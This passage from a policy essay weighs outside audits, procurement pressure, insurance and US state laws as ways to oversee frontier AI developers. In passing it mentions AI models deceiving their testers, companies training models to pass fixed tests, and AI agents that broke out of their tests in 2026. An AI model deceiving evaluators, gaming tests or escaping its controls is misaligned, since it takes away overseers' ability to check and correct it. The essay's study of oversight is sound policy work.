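Governments that hire private security companies can favour those with ICoCA status, and some already do. They could do the same when buying AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

Pressure from buyers may be weaker in frontier AI than in private security. A ministry can usually find another guard company, but only two or three developers may offer the AI capability it wants, and rejecting one could leave it with a worse system. Buyers also care most about the product they are buying, while some of the risk comes from models that developers use only internally. Brundage and colleagues note that commercial incentives have persuaded many manufacturers to have their products tested, but that full participation has often required a legal mandate.

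Advanced chips give governments another kind of leverage, which has no close parallel in mining. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. He suggests that governments could let a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if they did not.

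### A few companies in a race

Belfield thinks oversight could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. A regulator could get to know each of them well, and everyone would notice if one left a code. But a small membership makes expulsion harder. The UN Global Compact can remove thousands of participants and continue, whereas a code with six members may lose the company that most needs watching if it expels one.

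Frontier AI companies also compete on speed more than mining companies do. A mining company loses little by spending an extra month training guards, because the ore stays in the ground, but an AI developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may see a rival release first. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it made its promise to pause depend on its lead over competitors.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses game theory to study a race between AI companies. In its model, punishing every company that takes risks can lead to bad outcomes for society. Outcomes are better when companies can choose whether to make a binding safety promise and only those that break it face a penalty. This supports voluntary codes only if they include sanctions, which most of the AI commitments lack. Sanctions also require someone to find out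 that a company broke its promise.

### One company's accident

Chemical companies and nuclear operators had reason to police each other because an accident at one plant damaged the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts the same for AI, where one developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry". It also predicts that companies will take too little care, because a company that cuts corners keeps the savings while its competitors bear much of the harm from an accident.

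Its remedy is compulsory insurance, preferably through a mutual insurer that the developers own. The insurer would set safety rules for all of them and check compliance. This resembles the arrangement among American nuclear operators, which also had a regulator behind it. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators, and none of their main commitments lets them inspect one another. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a code with an insurer or regulator behind it, but gives little support to one that relies on companies to protect their shared reputation.

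### How quickly the criteria age

The Voluntary Principles date from 2000, and their advice on vetting guards is still usable. AI developers, however, change their models and the software around them all the time, so an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. If assessments were two to three years apart, as at GNI, developers would release several generations of models between them.

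Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each thing about as often as it changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once a year, examine a major training run or release when it happens, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically in between. A certificate would state which model and safeguards it covers and would lapse if either changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

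### Governments that can check

Many of the worst allegations against mining companies came from countries with weak courts and police. The leading Western AI developers are based in countries with working courts, and some governments have staff who can test models themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart has much less. By comparison, METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

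Accurate audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could punish the worst plants. This suggests that audits will change AI companies' conduct only if someone with power over those companies acts on the findings.

### Proposals for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside party check whether a company is following its own safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, meaning a review of whether the framework would keep the risks low enough if the company followed it. A company with a weak framework could pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy review.

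The review could be done in several ways. In the minimalist version, one of the four largest accounting firms would read material such as organisation charts and public documents, on no fixed schedule. The company would announce that a review had taken place, but would not delay any action because of the findings. In the comprehensive version, the accountants would work with specialists every 12 months, interview staff and examine technical systems. The company would publish a summary and hold back certain actions until it complied in key areas.

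The minimalist review would be almost useless to outsiders. A company that failed it could still truthfully announce that it had been reviewed, and would gain some reputation by doing so.

The comprehensive version also turns the framework into a list of specific controls. For instance, if a company promises to restrict access to its model weights, the reviewer might look for a register of authorised staff and evidence that someone checks the access logs. Such a list cannot make a promise verifiable if it is as vague as the "may consider" clauses in many frameworks.

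Few organisations have all the skills needed to review a frontier AI company's compliance. The accounting firms know how to review compliance but have little expertise in frontier AI, while specialist evaluators in 2025 knew the technology but had little experience with compliance reviews. A joint team could cover both, although it may be less clear who is responsible for a mistake. More reviewers also means more people who could leak or misuse secrets. In one case Homewood and colleagues cite, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

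### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge both compliance and adequacy, and to cover the whole company as well as its released models. They grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
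|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Models through an interface, selected documents and key staff, for weeks or a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Samples of logs, records of decisions and staff from several departments, for months | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
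| 3, high | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of this plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced ones. Evidence from older codes favours starting at the second level where possible. A first-level audit largely accepts the company's statements, so it cannot detect decoupling. A second-level auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its release rules with what staff did.

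METR's arrangement at Anthropic falls between levels two and three. METR has access to internal systems, which goes beyond the samples at level two, but Anthropic excludes some subjects, while a level-three auditor could examine anything. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might carry out such audits. They know what auditors need, but they would also benefit from more demand for their work.

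### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues would ban payments that depend on an audit's result and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Auditing firms would have to keep audits separate from consulting, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. The proposal also includes standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

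They would also limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. In other industries, a common limit is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. This limit is hard to meet with so few frontier developers, since an auditor that worked only for five equally large developers would get 20% of its fees from each.

These rules still let the company choose and pay its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. At the third level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone else to pay. They list insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as possible funding sources for audits in general, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how they perform. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. That reason is weaker for a catastrophe so large that the insurer could not pay the claims.

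Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about technical methods for verifying how companies run their models. It rates three of these methods as blocked under pure self-regulation because their results mean little without a trusted outside certifier. An industry could set up an independent certifier, but that would go beyond self-regulation as the paper defines it.

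### The state laws

Five American state laws supply some of what the voluntary commitments lack.

| Law | Status | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosure and incident reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |
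| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | State-designated verification organisations, which companies may use voluntarily |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Registration of AI auditors |

California's SB 53 makes a company's promises public and lets the state punish false ones. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), companies and the public can report potential safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. New York has adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging, because the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

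Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Illinois requires one from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer must also publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. That rule addresses the quiet weakening of promises that Stelling and colleagues found.

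The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer therefore still has some freedom to set itself easy targets. It also hires its own auditor. The law requires auditors to be independent and to have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), but professional rules alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

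The fines under Illinois's AI safety law are modest. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit of 3% of yearly turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. The Illinois agency may also publish a list of compliant developers, and if large customers consult it, being removed could cost a company more than the fine. The list would resemble a code's membership list, except that the state would decide who belongs on it.

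The Illinois, New York and California laws do little directly for people harmed by a model. Wilson Sonsini notes that individuals cannot sue under the first two, while California's lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

California's newer laws deal with the supply of auditors. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate verification organisations under the bill. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and says the organisations must be independent of the companies they assess. The legislature passed AB 1405 alongside SB 813, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists both as law since 9 September.

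An early version of SB 813 would have given companies a stronger reason to take part. Private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The official summary of the final version mentions no such presumption. Dropping it avoids rewarding companies for passing a weak audit, but also gives them less reason to seek a strict one. A draft federal bill would address this by requiring large developers to hire licensed verifiers, DLA Piper reports, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

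### When a breach cannot be undone

Older codes rely heavily on corrective plans, which let a member learn from its failures. These plans are already hard on the people harmed before the member improves. They might be useless after an AI-assisted pandemic or the loss of control of a powerful model, because nobody could repair the damage.

A good record is also weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare and enormous. If developers together ran a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of five years without one (0.98⁵). A code that relied on bad outcomes to reveal problems could therefore look successful until a catastrophe happened. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes one alternative from nuclear regulation, under which developers would have to show that certain risks are below fixed limits before they proceed.

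The objection is strongest for the worst risks, but many breaches do give warning. When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026, companies learned that their controls were weak while they could still stop the agents. Brundage and colleagues recommend studying such near misses, as the aviation industry does. But they also describe how Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Even a mature system with a regulator can therefore miss a fatal fault. A voluntary code has weaker powers, so it should not be the only protection against a one-off disaster. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, although it also describes self-regulation as a common foundation for stronger rules.

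### When the criteria freeze

Fixed criteria can do harm in a field this young. Food safety rests on more than a century of research, while AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. If a code or law prescribed today's tests, companies might train their models to pass them and stop looking for problems the tests leave out. Fixed criteria can also become outdated. Early rules identified dangerous models largely by the computing power used to train them, but Brundage and colleagues note that newer methods of training and running models have made the computing power used in the first stage of training a less reliable guide.

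They therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. SB 53 takes a smaller step by having a state department recommend updates to the law every year. But an auditor who is free to choose the method can choose an easy test to keep a client. It is safer to give auditors this discretion after settling who appoints them, who pays them and what they may publish.

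Those rules on appointment, payment and publication should stay useful for a long time, as should duties to keep logs and protect employees who speak to auditors, so lawmakers can set them now with less risk of locking in outdated science. But a company can follow lasting procedural rules without becoming any safer, as may have happened when Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems. Auditors will therefore have to keep testing the models directly, with methods they expect to replace.
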